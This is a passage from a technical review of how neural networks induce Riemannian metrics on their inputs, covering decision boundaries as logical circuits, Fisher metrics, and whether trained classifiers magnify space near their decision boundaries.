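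A stricter test is whether an attack designed for one network also fools another, since this compares the directions to which they are most sensitive. In the synthetic tasks of Stevinson and colleagues, networks with over 95% accuracy shared only 5% of successful attacks when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 98% when they were strongly correlated. Networks can solve the same task equally well and still be sensitive to very different directions.

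Disagreement is hard to interpret too, because two networks might use the same features with different thresholds. It can also come from chance differences between training runs. When Somepalli and colleagues randomly changed 20% of the training labels, networks just large enough to fit the data had fragmented decision regions that differed from run to run. Much wider networks had smoother regions and agreed more.

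An untrained control would show how much of the agreement comes from training. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) uses one to study the shape of decision regions. It takes closed loops of inputs with the same predicted class and tries to fill each loop with a surface that stays in that class. With the same computing budget, this worked for all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. Trained networks may therefore agree partly because they all tend to have simple regions, whichever features they use.

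### The boundary as a logical circuit

Margins and agreement scores don't show how a network combines its features. Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, rewrite a two-class ReLU network exactly as linear tests joined by AND and OR. The method uses the fact that a ReLU returns the larger of 0 and its input. With $s = x_1 + x_2$, the exclusive-or network becomes

$$f = \max(0, s) + \min(0, 2 - 2s) - 0.5$$

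For $f$ to be at least zero, some option in the maximum has to work with both options in the minimum. Choosing 0 in the maximum fails, because choosing 0 in the minimum then leaves −0.5. Choosing $s$ leaves two tests:

$$s - 0.5 \ge 0 \quad \text{AND} \quad 1.5 - s \ge 0$$

This is the network's complete rule for class 1. The earlier explanation based on a single linear region stopped at $s = 1$.

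Converting a large network directly would produce an enormous number of tests. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that the conversion needs only the activation patterns found on the decision boundary. In one example with two inputs, they reduced a network with about 700,000 parameters to six linear tests.

They also trained networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Parts of the resulting circuits picked out individual digits, even though the training labels gave only the two groups. One network had 100% training accuracy but only 78% test accuracy. The likely cause, found from its circuit, was a component that should have excluded 4s but had memorised the training examples. The network misclassified 45% of the 4s in the test set. Replacing the component with a network trained to separate 4s from 5–9 reduced that figure to 9% and raised overall test accuracy to 83%.

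This repair is better evidence than a readable circuit alone, because every ReLU network has such a circuit, including one with random weights. But the researchers chose the replacement's training task using the digits' identities, which the original labels did not include, so part of the improvement may come from that extra information. The method is also hard to scale. Snyder and Vishwanath say that efficiently finding the activation patterns on the boundary is an open problem, and that searching a grid of inputs becomes impossible in high dimensions.

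## The metric a network induces on its inputs

An induced metric gives every small input change a length that describes how strongly the network responds to it, whereas a decision boundary shows only where the predicted class changes.

A small change $\delta$ to an input $x$ moves a chosen layer by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is that layer's Jacobian. Turning this vector into a length takes a rule for measuring length within the layer, in the form of a symmetric matrix $H$. The squared length of the change is

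$$(J\delta)^\top H (J\delta) = \delta^\top g(x)\,\delta, \qquad g(x) = J(x)^\top H J(x)$$

The matrix $g(x)$ is the induced metric at $x$. Many papers call it the *pullback metric*, because it carries a measure of length back from the layer to the input. If $H$ is the identity matrix, lengths in the layer are Euclidean.

At (0.8, 0.1) in the exclusive-or network, only $h_1$ is on. With Euclidean length in the hidden layer,

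$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the metric induced by $s = x_1 + x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 is a change of length 0.1, and raising both inputs by 0.1 is a change of length 0.2. Raising one input and lowering the other by the same amount has length zero, because $s$ stays the same.

The eigenvectors of $g$ are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the square of the factor by which the network stretches small changes along its eigenvector. In this example the eigenvalue is 2 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The square root of the largest eigenvalue, $\sqrt{2}$, is the greatest factor by which the network stretches any small change at that point. When length in the layer is Euclidean, this factor is called the *local expansion*.

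### Paths and shortest distances

Over a longer change, $g$ can vary along the way, so the length depends on the path. If $\gamma(t)$ traces a path from one input to another as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, its length is

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(t)^\top g(\gamma(t))\, \gamma'(t)}\; dt$$

This equals the length of the path that the chosen layer's output traces at the same time. The *induced distance* between two inputs is the length of the shortest path between them, and such a path is a *geodesic*. (Where no shortest path exists, the distance is the limit that ever shorter paths approach.)

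Between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) of the exclusive-or problem, $s$ rises from 0 to 2, and the hidden representation moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The length of this hidden path is $1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.41. No path between the two corners is shorter under the induced metric, because the hidden representation depends only on $s$. The straight-line distance between the two hidden representations is about 2.24, but that line passes through hidden vectors that the network never produces.

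Measured at the output $f$, the same two corners are 2 apart even though $f$ is −0.5 at both, because any path between them has to take $f$ up to 0.5 and back down. An induced distance can therefore exceed the difference between the two outputs. The points (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) are at distance zero.

Finding geodesics in an input space with thousands of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually use approximations. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026), which applies induced metrics to language-model prompts, integrates along the straight line between two inputs. The exact length of that line under the induced metric is never less than the induced distance.

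### Volume and curvature

The *volume element* $\sqrt{\det g}$ is the factor by which the network scales the volume of a small patch of input space. If a layer triples lengths in one direction and halves them in a perpendicular one, $g$ has eigenvalues 9 and 0.25, and small areas grow by a factor of 1.5.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues derive a formula for the volume element of a network with one hidden layer. For two inputs and ReLU units, leaving out a scaling constant, it reduces to

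$$\det g = \sum_{j<k} (w_{j1} w_{k2} - w_{j2} w_{k1})^2$$

where the sum runs over pairs of units that are both on. A pair contributes only if its weight vectors are not parallel. In the exclusive-or network both weight vectors are (1, 1), so the volume element is zero everywhere. The hidden layer squashes the plane onto a bent line.

Curvature here is a property of the metric, not of a decision boundary. One measure, the Ricci scalar, compares the volume of a small ball with the volume it would have in flat space. By this measure, the surface of a sphere has positive curvature, but a sheet of paper rolled into a tube has zero curvature because rolling doesn't change distances within the sheet. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that with two inputs and one hidden layer, every contribution to the curvature involves three different units. A layer of two units therefore induces a flat metric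 wherever the metric is non-degenerate, even if the activation function is smooth and curved.

If lengths are measured by Euclidean distance in a layer of a ReLU network, the Jacobian $J$ is constant within each linear region, so the metric $g$ is constant there and has no curvature. With two inputs, all the curvature is at points where region boundaries cross or bend, just as the curvature of a cube's surface is all at its corners. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues mostly measure volume instead, because curvature takes a lot of computation.

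### Directions of zero length

Most classifiers have far more inputs than outputs, so $g$ must give some directions zero length. Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, note that a metric based on class probabilities has fewer non-zero eigenvalues than there are classes. MNIST has 784 pixels per image and ten classes. Since the ten probabilities add up to 1, at most nine eigenvalues are non-zero.

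A direction has zero length if moving the input along it does not change the chosen layer, to first order. Which directions have zero length therefore depends on the layer. The network that Tron and Fioresi trained on MNIST has a layer of 128 units just before its ten outputs. Up to 128 independent input directions can change that layer, but at most nine can change the output probabilities, so many input changes may alter the hidden layer without affecting the prediction.

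Tron and Fioresi illustrate this by changing an image of a digit in small steps. At each step they took the same direction and followed either the part with zero length under the metric or the rest. Following the zero-length part changed the image but not the predicted probabilities, while following the rest changed the predicted label.

A direction with zero length at one input can still matter, as the zero gradient at (−1, 0) in the exclusive-or network showed. Cavanagh and colleagues note more generally that the length may not stay zero along a longer path.

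If any eigenvalue is zero, the volume element is zero. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues explain that one can then take the square root of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues, which measures volume over the remaining directions. In the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network, this gives $\sqrt{2}$ for $s$ between 0 and 1, and 2 for $s$ above 1.

These values are hard to compare between points with different numbers of non-zero eigenvalues. In the earlier layer with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 where both inputs are positive, and 1 and 0 where only $x_1$ is positive. The reduced volume is 1 in both quadrants, although the layer preserves areas in the first and flattens the second onto a line. A map of the reduced volume should therefore also show the number of non-zero eigenvalues.

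### What the theorems establish

In 2017, Hauser and Ray, in *Principles of Riemannian Geometry in Neural Networks*, showed how to compute the induced metric one layer at a time. Start with the measure of length at the output and work backwards. If $J_l$ is the Jacobian of the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$, then

$$g_l = J_l^\top g_{l+1} J_l$$

Their theory treats layers as smooth changes of coordinates and, where the width varies, requires each Jacobian to have the same rank everywhere. As they note, ReLU is not a proper change of coordinates because it is not reversible. A residual layer with ReLU is not always reversible either, although they state that it is. For example, $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x)$ equals 1 at both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$.

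The experiments used small networks with tanh activations, a smooth alternative to ReLU, on two-dimensional spirals. Circles drawn at the output became ellipses when traced back to the input, which illustrates well what an induced metric is. The experiments don't show what training contributed, because they didn't include an untrained network for comparison.

Benfenati and Marta (2022) study directions of zero length in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*. For networks with smooth, reversible activation functions and weight matrices of full rank, they prove that two inputs are at distance zero exactly when some path joins them along which the output never changes. Inputs at distance zero therefore have the same output, but inputs with the same output can be a positive distance apart, as (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in the exclusive-or network. (In their conclusion,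 they also claim that inputs with the same output are at distance zero, but one of their own examples has four separate curves with the same output.) They also prove that merging all inputs at distance zero from each other produces a smooth space with the same dimension as the set of possible outputs.

The zero-length directions thus fit together into surfaces on which the output is constant. Tron and Fioresi prove that in ReLU classifiers, away from region boundaries, the remaining directions also fit together into surfaces, which contain only changes that affect the output. They do so because the class templates are fixed within a region, so the remaining directions are the same at every point and form a flat surface.

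With smooth activations, the directions that change the network's output generally don't fit together into a surface. A car can't roll sideways, but a driver can move it sideways by combining steering with forward and backward motion. Similarly, a small loop of moves along these directions can produce a net movement in a new direction. Tron and Fioresi tested this at 100 random points for networks trained on MNIST. With ReLU, such loops added no new directions to the nine at each point. With GELU, they raised the number to about 45, so no nine-dimensional surface follows the original directions everywhere for the GELU network.

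Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, extend their framework to ReLU. The metric is then constant within each region, but both the metric and the number of zero-length directions can jump at region boundaries. They argue that neighbouring regions always have different metrics, so jumps in the metric reveal the boundaries. This is correct for a single layer with Euclidean length, because turning on a unit with weight vector $w$ adds the non-zero matrix $ww^\top$ to $g$.

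The output metric of a whole network need not change at a boundary between linear regions. At $s = 1$ in the exclusive-or network, the gradient of $f$ flips from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). Reversing the sign of $J$ leaves $J^\top J$ unchanged, so both gradients give the same metric, and someone looking for jumps in the output metric would miss this boundary.

These theorems hold regardless of what a network has learned. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues point out that the formal work by both pairs of researchers does not describe how training shapes the metric. Researchers can find that out only by measuring trained networks, and their results depend on which metric they choose.

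### Choosing the layer and the measure of length

*Riemannian Optimization in Modular Systems* (Pehle and Slotine, 2026) observes that a network does not come with one correct metric. Common choices are Euclidean length in a hidden layer, Euclidean length on the logits, and the *Fisher metric* on the predicted probabilities.

The Fisher metric matches the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* for small changes. For probability distributions $p$ and $q$, the divergence is

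$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Let $q_i = p_i + \varepsilon_i$ with every $\varepsilon_i$ small. Then

$$\ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = -\ln\left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{p_i}\right) \approx -\frac{\varepsilon_i}{p_i} + \frac{\varepsilon_i^2}{2p_i^2}$$

Multiply by $p_i$ and add up over the classes. The first terms cancel, because both distributions sum to 1 and the $\varepsilon_i$ therefore sum to zero. This leaves

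$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \frac{\varepsilon_i^2}{p_i}$$

The sum on the right is the squared Fisher length of the change, so the divergence is half the squared length.

It also helps to write this length in terms of logits. If the logits change by small amounts $\Delta z_i$, softmax changes each probability by about $p_i(\Delta z_i - m)$, where $m = \sum_j p_j \Delta z_j$ is the average change weighted by probability. Substituting gives

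$$\sum_i \frac{\varepsilon_i^2}{p_i} \approx \sum_i p_i (\Delta z_i - m)^2$$

The squared Fisher length is therefore the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. In matrix form, $H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Tron and Fioresi call the resulting $g$ the *data information matrix*.

In the exclusive-or network, the logit of class 0 is fixed at zero, so softmax gives class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-f})$, and the variance of the change in the logits is $p(1-p)(\Delta f)^2$. Where the gradient of $f$ isn't zero, its squared length is 2, so the non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher metric is $2p(1-p)$. The table compares this eigenvalue with those from the two Euclidean choices.

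| Position | $p$ | Hidden layer | Logit | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = -1$ | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $s = 0.5$ (decision boundary) | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Just below $s = 1$ | 0.62 | 2 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Just above $s = 1$ | 0.62 | 4 | 2 | 0.47 |
| $s = 1.5$ (decision boundary) | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| $s = 3$ | 0.18 | 4 | 2 | 0.30 |

In the hidden layer, the eigenvalue jumps at $s = 1$, in the middle of class 1, and neither decision boundary stands out. On the logit, the eigenvalue is 2 everywhere above $s = 0$. Only the Fisher metric is largest at the decision boundaries. This peak comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which is always largest at $p = 0.5$, rather than from the Jacobian. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe magnification near boundaries under the Fisher metric as in some sense necessary when a network classifies points correctly. Finding magnification under the Fisher metric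 in a trained network is therefore weaker evidence of learning than finding it in a hidden layer.

Each choice also responds to some changes that we might want to ignore:

- Multiplying the weights and bias of $h_2$ by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the network's function the same. But in the hidden layer, the eigenvalue above $s = 1$ rises from 4 to 202.
- Replacing the logits $(f, 0)$ with $(f/2, -f/2)$ leaves every probability the same, yet halves the eigenvalue on the logits from 2 to 1.
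- Multiplying $f$ by 10 leaves every predicted class the same and makes the network more confident. The Fisher eigenvalue becomes 50 at the decision boundaries and only about 1.3 at $s = 1$, so a slight peak turns into a very sharp one.

The first two changes don't affect the Fisher metric, so it is the most natural choice for questions about predicted probabilities. It can't replace a hidden-layer metric for questions about how the network represents its inputs.

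In some cases the choice of $H$ may matter little. *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (Bond, Özlü and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a modelling decision and tests one alternative, on a model that estimates a camera's position and orientation from images. Replacing Euclidean length with a measure suited to rotations hardly changed the ranking of which image patches mattered most (the rank correlation was 0.995). But this is one test on one model, and both measures applied to the same nine output numbers, so the change was much smaller than moving from a hidden layer to probabilities.

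Tron and Fioresi computed the Fisher metric of a network they had trained on MNIST, using 10,000 points from each of several datasets. On a logarithmic scale, the median of the largest eigenvalue was −3.1 for MNIST images, between 0.1 and 0.7 for four other image datasets, and 1.2 for random noise. Comparison with a randomly weighted network indicated that this pattern appeared during training. They interpret the small eigenvalues as a sign that the metric comes close to losing dimensions near the training data.

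Confidence alone could produce the same pattern. As one class's probability approaches 1, the variance of the logit changes shrinks towards zero, even if the logits remain just as sensitive to the input. Tron and Fioresi attribute the small eigenvalues to near-certain predictions. Repeating the measurement with Euclidean length on the logits would show whether training had also made the logits less sensitive around MNIST images.

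## Whether networks are most sensitive at their decision boundaries

A classifier has to separate similar inputs that lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so we might expect it to stretch the input space there. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues hypothesized that standard gradient-based training on a classification task makes a deep network enlarge the volume element near its decision boundaries. Their hypothesis concerns the hidden layers, not the predicted probabilities, which usually change fastest near a boundary for reasons that have little to do with what the hidden layers have learned.

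The idea comes from Amari and Wu's 1999 work on support vector machines, a kernel method whose decision boundary depends only on certain training examples, called *support vectors*, which tend to lie near it. They proposed training the classifier once and then replacing its kernel $k$ with

$$\tilde{k}(x, y) = h(x)\,h(y)\,k(x, y), \qquad h(x) = \sum_{v} e^{-\lVert x - v \rVert^2 / 2\tau^2}$$

where the sum runs over the support vectors $v$. For a suitable width $\tau$, the new kernel enlarges volumes near the support vectors and therefore near the boundary. Retraining with it could improve accuracy on small tasks. Amari and Wu added the magnification by hand, whereas the 2023 hypothesis says that ordinary training produces it.

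Before training, a very wide hidden layer with random Gaussian weights induces a spherically symmetric metric. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that the metric's volume element falls with distance from the origin for the error function, an S-shaped activation, and rises for power activations such as $z^2$.

### What a probability output guarantees

In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) calculate where an ideal classifier, one with the lowest possible loss on unlimited data, is most sensitive. They measure sensitivity by local expansion, the largest factor by which the classifier stretches any small input change.

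Suppose that two classes are equally common and that each forms a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$, centred at $\mu_0$ or $\mu_1$. The best boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. Let $r$ be an input's distance from this plane, counted as positive on the side of class 1, and let

$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}{\sigma^2}$$

If $p$ is the probability of class 1, comparing the two Gaussian densities gives

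$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\lVert x - \mu_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_1 \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \alpha r$$

This is the ideal logit for a network trained with *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers. It has slope $\alpha$ everywhere, so its expansion is the same at the boundary as anywhere else. The probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\alpha r})$, and its expansion is

$$\alpha\, p(1-p) = \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

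The function $\mathrm{sech}(u) = 2/(e^u + e^{-u})$ equals 1 at $u = 0$ and falls towards zero on both sides, so this expansion peaks at the boundary.

With squared error and targets of −1 and 1, the ideal output is the average target at each input, $2p - 1$, and its expansion is twice that of the probability. The table shows all three expansions for $\alpha = 2$. This is the case, for example, when the centres are 2 apart and $\sigma = 1$, which puts the centre of class 1 at $r = 1$.

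| Expansion measured at | $r = 0$ (boundary) | $r = 1$ | $r = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Logit, cross-entropy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output, squared error | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |

All three outputs have the same decision boundary, so the boundary's location alone doesn't determine where a network is most sensitive. The peak in the probability comes entirely from the factor $p(1-p)$, as it did for the Fisher metric of the exclusive-or network. Panahi and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on 20,000 points, and its probability expansion peaked at 0.507, close to the 0.5 predicted by the ideal curve.

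The ideal logit has a constant slope only because the two clouds have the same shape. If one cloud is wider, the slope varies, and even a measure based on probabilities can peak away from the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) show this in *Category learning in deep neural networks* for the squared Fisher length of a unit step, which they call the *categorical Fisher information*. Its peak moves towards the wider class when the spreads differ.

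They describe the shift as typically small, but its size depends on how much the classes overlap. For two one-dimensional classes centred at −1 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, their formulas give a peak about 0.1 from the boundary. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak is at about 0.80, near the centre of the wider class.

### Boundaries between more than two classes

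With three or more classes, a boundary can be a local minimum of sensitivity. Panahi and colleagues prove this for round Gaussian classes whose centres are all equally far apart. With three classes, the probabilities on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 have the form $(a, a, 1-2a)$, with $a$ between 1/3 and 1/2. The expansion peaks at the boundary where $a$ is above about 0.379. Near the point where all three classes meet, $a$ falls below this value, and the expansion rises as the input leaves the boundary in either direction.

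In this model, the expansion is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, the matrix from the Fisher metric. At a boundary point with probabilities (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), this eigenvalue is 0.35. Moving straight into class 1's region until the probabilities are about (0.46, 0.25, 0.29) raises it to 0.37. Because the third class is nearly tied with the other two, the output soon becomes most sensitive to the contrast between class 1 and the other two classes, and this sensitivity peaks when class 1 has a probability of about one half.

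Panahi and colleagues found the same switch in a small network trained on three classes, with a dip at $a = 0.35$ and a peak at $a = 0.40$. In theory, the direction of greatest stretch is exactly perpendicular to the boundary at both values of $a$. A network at a boundary can therefore be more sensitive to movement across it than to movement in any other direction, and still become more sensitive as the input moves away.

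However, the theorem concerns the largest stretch, not the volume element. With two inputs, the factor by which small areas grow is proportional to the product of the three probabilities, and this product is always highest at the boundary on a path that crosses it at a right angle. In the example, moving away from the boundary reduces the area factor by about 9% and increases the largest stretch by 7%. The dip in the largest stretch therefore doesn't contradict a hypothesis about volume, but it could mislead anyone who looks for boundaries where the largest stretch peaks.

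### Tests on hidden layers

Nothing above implies that a hidden layer must be most sensitive at the decision boundary, and the hidden layer of the exclusive-or network was not. If trained networks do magnify their boundaries in hidden layers, that is an empirical result about training.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer on 400 points in a square, where the true boundary was a sine wave. Before training, the volume element had no clear relation to the wave. After training, it was largest near the crests and troughs of the boundary. With 5 hidden units, the shape of the wave was poorly resolved, but with 250 the volume element had a clear peak close to the boundary.

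The MNIST network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units. Along a gradual blend from one test image to another, the volume element varied without clear structure at the start of training. By the end, it was low near the two real images and high in the middle, roughly where the predicted digit changed. Across a triangle of blends with a different digit at each corner, it was largest near the centre, where several decision boundaries met.

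They found the same pattern in ResNet-34, a much deeper network, trained on CIFAR-10 to a test accuracy of 92%. This network used GELU activations, and a ReLU version gave similar results. The final hidden layer has only 512 units for 3,072 inputs, so they measured volume over the 512 directions with non-zero length.

The magnification at the boundary is relative to the space around the images. During training, the volume element fell at the photographs for which the paper shows the eigenvalues of the ResNet-34 metric. The difference may therefore come as much from compression around the images as from expansion at the boundary.

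The contrast also grew with depth. It was weakest in the first of ResNet-34's four blocks and strongest in the last, and a network with three small hidden layers showed a similar trend on the sine wave. We would expect this if early layers compute general features and later ones increasingly separate the classes.

The main weakness of the image experiments is that they rely on low-dimensional slices. The middle of each path is a blend of two images, and a network might be unusually sensitive to blends simply because they are unfamiliar. Two other slices count against this explanation. In a triangle between three frog images, the network classified every point as a frog, and the volume element varied only slightly. In a triangle between three aeroplane images, the network misclassified part of the triangle as a ship, and the volume element rose near the boundary of that part.

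Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also used ambiguous digits produced by a generative model rather than by pixel-by-pixel blending. The average volume element was larger for these than for clean MNIST digits in the three classes they show (0, 7 and 9). They say a more rigorous investigation is needed. They could not extend the analysis to larger networks because computing the exact volume element for a single image took more than 80 GB of memory with ResNet-50.

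Networks trained without labels can also magnify areas near decision boundaries. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found this in a ResNet-34 trained with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, after fitting a linear classifier to its features to define the boundaries. For SimCLR, another self-supervised method, they report no clear pattern in the main text, but in an appendix they report that the volume element dips at the boundaries. They suspect that Euclidean length is the wrong measure for SimCLR, which rescales every feature vector to the same length. Measuring distances on the resulting sphere might restore the effect, but they leave this to future work.

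An earlier version of the paper, *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations* (Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan, 2022), also claimed that training reduces curvature along decision boundaries. The group later found that their software had consistently overestimated curvature and called those results unreliable, but they checked that the magnification result was unaffected. The newest version, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the claim in the title with a question, but its abstract still includes the claim that trained classifiers magnify areas along decision boundaries.

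### Lyapunov exponents and ridges

Another line of research treats the layers of a network as steps in time and asks how quickly a small change to the input grows as it passes through them. If $\Lambda(x)$ is the local expansion from the input to layer $L$, the maximal *finite-time Lyapunov exponent* is

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{L} \ln \Lambda(x)$$

For example, an expansion of 8 over three layers gives $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so each layer doubles the length of the change on average. For a given layer, the exponent and the expansion peak at the same inputs.

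In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained tanh networks to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. In narrow networks, the Lyapunov exponent at the last hidden layer was largest along a ridge that followed the circle. The ridge sharpened as they added layers, until the total expansion on it levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to the task, which only requires the output to change by about 1 over the typical distance between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary.

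The ridge gradually disappeared as the layers became wider. Storm and colleagues suggest that wide networks can separate the classes differently. Even with random weights, a very wide hidden layer turns the inputs into so many features that training only the output weights may be enough. When they trained only those weights, the error fell as width increased, but training the whole network gave a lower error.

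Zavatone-Veth and colleagues saw something similar on the exclusive-or task. As they increased the number of hidden units from 10 to 500, the volume element came closer to depending only on distance from the origin, yet the networks still learned the task. This seems to conflict with their sine wave results, where the widest network had the clearest peak. The results may differ because the sine wave boundary is harder to fit, so even a network with 250 units had to change its hidden weights considerably.

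For MNIST, Storm and colleagues used a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units. Test images with larger exponents were more likely to be misclassified, and the average prediction of ten separately trained networks was less certain for these images. The images are real, so this evidence avoids the problem with blends. But it is indirect, because error and uncertainty only suggest that an image is close to a boundary.

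Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, trained two neural differential equations, in which a continuous flow replaces discrete layers, to distinguish two interlocking crescents of points. In both models, the ridge of high Lyapunov exponents had the same shape as the decision boundary, but the two did not fully overlap in the model where they were compared closely. The exponent covers only the flow, whereas the boundary also depends on the final affine layer.

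The two models differed in their second exponent, which measures the smaller stretch. In one model it was positive and also peaked along the ridge, so the flow magnified areas there. In the other it was negative and had a minimum along the ridge, so the flow stretched the space in one direction and squeezed it in the other. A ridge in the largest stretch therefore does not by itself show that the volume element peaks at the boundary.

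### Sensitivity that the output ignores

A hidden layer can also be highly sensitive to changes that never reach the output. In a constructed example, Panahi and colleagues use a layer with two units that depend only on the first input:

$$h_1 = \tanh(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \tanh(2(x_1 - 1))$$

The output is $h_1$ alone, so the decision boundary is $x_1 = 0$, where the output is also most sensitive. But the expansion into the hidden layer is 1.01 at the boundary and 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, where $h_2$ changes fastest.

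A small network that they trained with cross-entropy on two crescents gave a similar result. At 924 of 4,813 test points (19%), the expansion into the last hidden layer was greater than at the nearest point on the boundary. Among points sampled along lines perpendicular to the boundary, the figure was 44%. Even on this easy task, sensitivity in the hidden layer did not reliably indicate where the boundary was.

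Panahi and colleagues prove that hidden expansion peaks at the boundary under two main conditions. The part of the expansion that affects the output must fall off quickly enough away from the boundary, and the part that doesn't affect the output must stay small everywhere and be zero on the boundary itself. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce networks that meet the second condition.

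### Noise as a reason for magnification

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal give a theoretical reason to expect magnification in hidden layers. They start from *categorical perception*, the finding that people and other animals tell two similar stimuli apart more easily when the stimuli fall in different categories. They argue that this follows from efficient learning with noisy neurons, and extend the argument to artificial networks.

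They show that minimising cross-entropy implies maximising the information that the last hidden layer carries about the category. Suppose that the category depends on a single feature $x$ of the input, that the layer is wide, and that its units are slightly noisy. Let $Y$ be the category and $R$ the activity of the hidden layer. The feature carries information $I(Y; x)$ about the category, the layer carries $I(Y; R)$, and the amount lost to noise is approximately

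$$I(Y; x) - I(Y; R) \approx \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F_{\text{cat}}(x)}{F_{\text{code}}(x)}\right]$$

Here $F_{\text{cat}}$ is the categorical Fisher information from earlier, $F_{\text{code}}$ measures how well the noisy layer distinguishes nearby values of $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. A layer with limited sensitivity loses the least information if it is most sensitive where $F_{\text{cat}}$ is large, which is usually near a boundary. The best $F_{\text{code}}$ depends on what limits the layer, and under one information-theoretic constraint it equals $F_{\text{cat}}$. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained networks on Gaussian classes and on MNIST, and found that the two measures matched after learning.

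The argument depends on noise. In a layer without noise, stretching one part of the space and squeezing another loses no information if the change is reversible. Most networks are noiseless in use, although some training methods add noise (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal mention dropout). So the theory explains why magnification would help a noisy network, but it doesn't show that a noiseless one must develop it. An experiment could test whether noise is the cause. If it is, adding more noise to a hidden layer during training should change how strongly that layer magnifies the boundary.

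### Whether magnification improves a classifier

Amari and Wu wanted to magnify the boundary because they expected this to improve accuracy on new examples. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave open whether it generally does so in neural networks, and point out that it could also make a network too sensitive to small changes in its input.

Two experiments on the crescents deliberately changed the ridge, one weakening it and the other strengthening it. Kuehn and Wöhrer penalized large exponents. When they applied the penalty to the whole flow, the exponents fell almost equally everywhere, but the classification hardly changed because the final layer compensated. When they applied it only to the first fifth of the flow, part of the ridge disappeared and accuracy stayed the same. Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned their network to concentrate hidden expansion at the boundary. The number of test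 points with greater expansion than at the boundary fell from 924 to 6. Accuracy was 96.96%, compared with 96.94% for the same network after ordinary training. So on this simple task, a strong ridge was neither necessary for high accuracy nor harmful to it.

Both groups also report better robustness, but they mean different things by it. Kuehn and Wöhrer widened the band of low-confidence predictions around the boundary, which should make confident mistakes rarer without necessarily moving the boundary away from the data. Panahi and colleagues report that the median estimated distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18. They estimated this distance by dividing the size of the logit by the length of its gradient, which gives too high a value wherever the logit flattens out away from the boundary. For a logit of $\tanh(r)$, an input at $r = 1$ is exactly 1 from the boundary, but the estimate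 is 1.81. Their fine-tuning rewards this flattening, and its penalty on changes to the logits helps keep the boundary in place. Much of the apparent gain could therefore come from this overestimate rather than a larger margin.

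## Using induced metrics to compare computations and build counterfactuals

A peak in the volume element shows where a layer is sensitive, but not which input changes it responds to. The full metric contains that information but is hard to read. For a 784-pixel scan, it is a 784-by-784 matrix, and few people could interpret a direction made of hundreds of pixel changes. The metric is much easier to read if we replace the pixels with a few *task variables*, such as an object's angle or position.

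### Restricting the metric to task variables

Suppose the input depends on variables $p_1, \dots, p_k$, and let $z$ be the hidden representation at some layer. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, use the restricted metric

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial z}{\partial p_i} \cdot \frac{\partial z}{\partial p_j}$$

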